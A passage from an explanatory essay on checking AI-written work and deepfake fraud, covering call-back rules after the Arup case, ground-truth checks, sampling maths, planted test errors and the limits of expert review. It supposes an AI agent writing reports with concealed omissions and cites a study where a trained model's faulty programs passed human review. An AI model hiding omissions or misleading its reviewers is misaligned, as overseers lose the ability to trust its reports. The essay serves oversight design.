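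An employee in that position might well have felt that they had verified the request. One of the accused allegedly kept a handwritten script for these calls, meant to persuade victims not to discuss them with colleagues. A call-back procedure therefore needs a phone number from the company's own records and a rule that no executive can forbid the employee to use it. A second approver who was not on the call would also help, because the fraudster would have to deceive that person separately.

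A reviewer can test an agent's report against ground truth, an answer known independently of the agent. The reviewer might recalculate a total from the original files or run a program on cases the agent has not seen. Only this check, of those described here, directly measures correctness, but it covers only what the reviewer thinks to test. Wen and colleagues found the same gap with their programming model. The check is often impossible for advice and planning, because nobody knows the right answer in time.

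Full checks are slow, so an organisation may have to choose between skimming everything and checking a sample properly. Suppose an agent writes 100 reports a day, five of them with a concealed omission, and a reviewer has time to check eight against the original files. If the reviewer chooses at random, the chance of finding at least one omission is about 35% on any day and 88% over a five-day week. Most omissions would still get through. But after 20 days, the reviewer would have checked 160 reports and found about eight omissions, enough to estimate the true rate at between 2% and 10%, whereas skimming all 2,000 reports might reveal no omissions.

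A manager can measure how well reviewers perform by adding items with known errors to their queue. Airports do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%, and also finds 30 real ones. If planted and real errors are equally hard to find, there were about 50 real errors, and the reviewer missed about 20.

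That condition is the weak point, because managers can plant only the kinds of error they already know about, which are probably the ones reviewers have learned to find. If the reviewer catches only 20% of real errors, there were 150 of them and 120 got through. Managers also have to update the planted items as new generators appear. Too many planted items may make reviewers doubt genuine ones, as convincing voice clones did to listeners in Lavan and colleagues' study. Fifty test items give only a rough estimate, since a reviewer who catches 30 of them might have a true catch rate anywhere from 45% to 74%.

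### What experts can check

Many professionals would object that experiments on strangers' faces have little to do with their work. An accountant reviewing an AI-written report compares the figures with the ledger, regardless of whether the prose sounds human. On this view, people who know the subject and have enough time, suitable tools and access to the records are good judges of substance, and the experiments mostly show how people judge without these advantages.

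The careful checking by Hosking and colleagues and the expert grading at Epoch AI both support this, since each caught errors that a hurried or less informed reader could easily miss. Levy and colleagues found that background made no difference, but their finding only partly counters this point because they recruited people with degrees, not specialists in how these models work, and asked a question that few jobs involve.

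But each of the conditions matters. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study had experience and tools but only ten minutes, and they approved almost half of the trained model's faulty programs. Accountants with no access to the ledger have only the report to go on, so they are in much the same position as any other reader. Proper checks also take time, which reduces the benefit of using AI, so organisations will be tempted to shorten them, particularly after a long run of reports in which nobody has found a mistake.

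People can also disregard their own expertise when something looks real. The Arup employee knew enough about the company's payments to be rightly suspicious of a secret transaction. If company rules had required staff to confirm any such request by calling the British office on a number from the company directory, the employee's doubts would have led to a check that did not depend on recognising a fake face.
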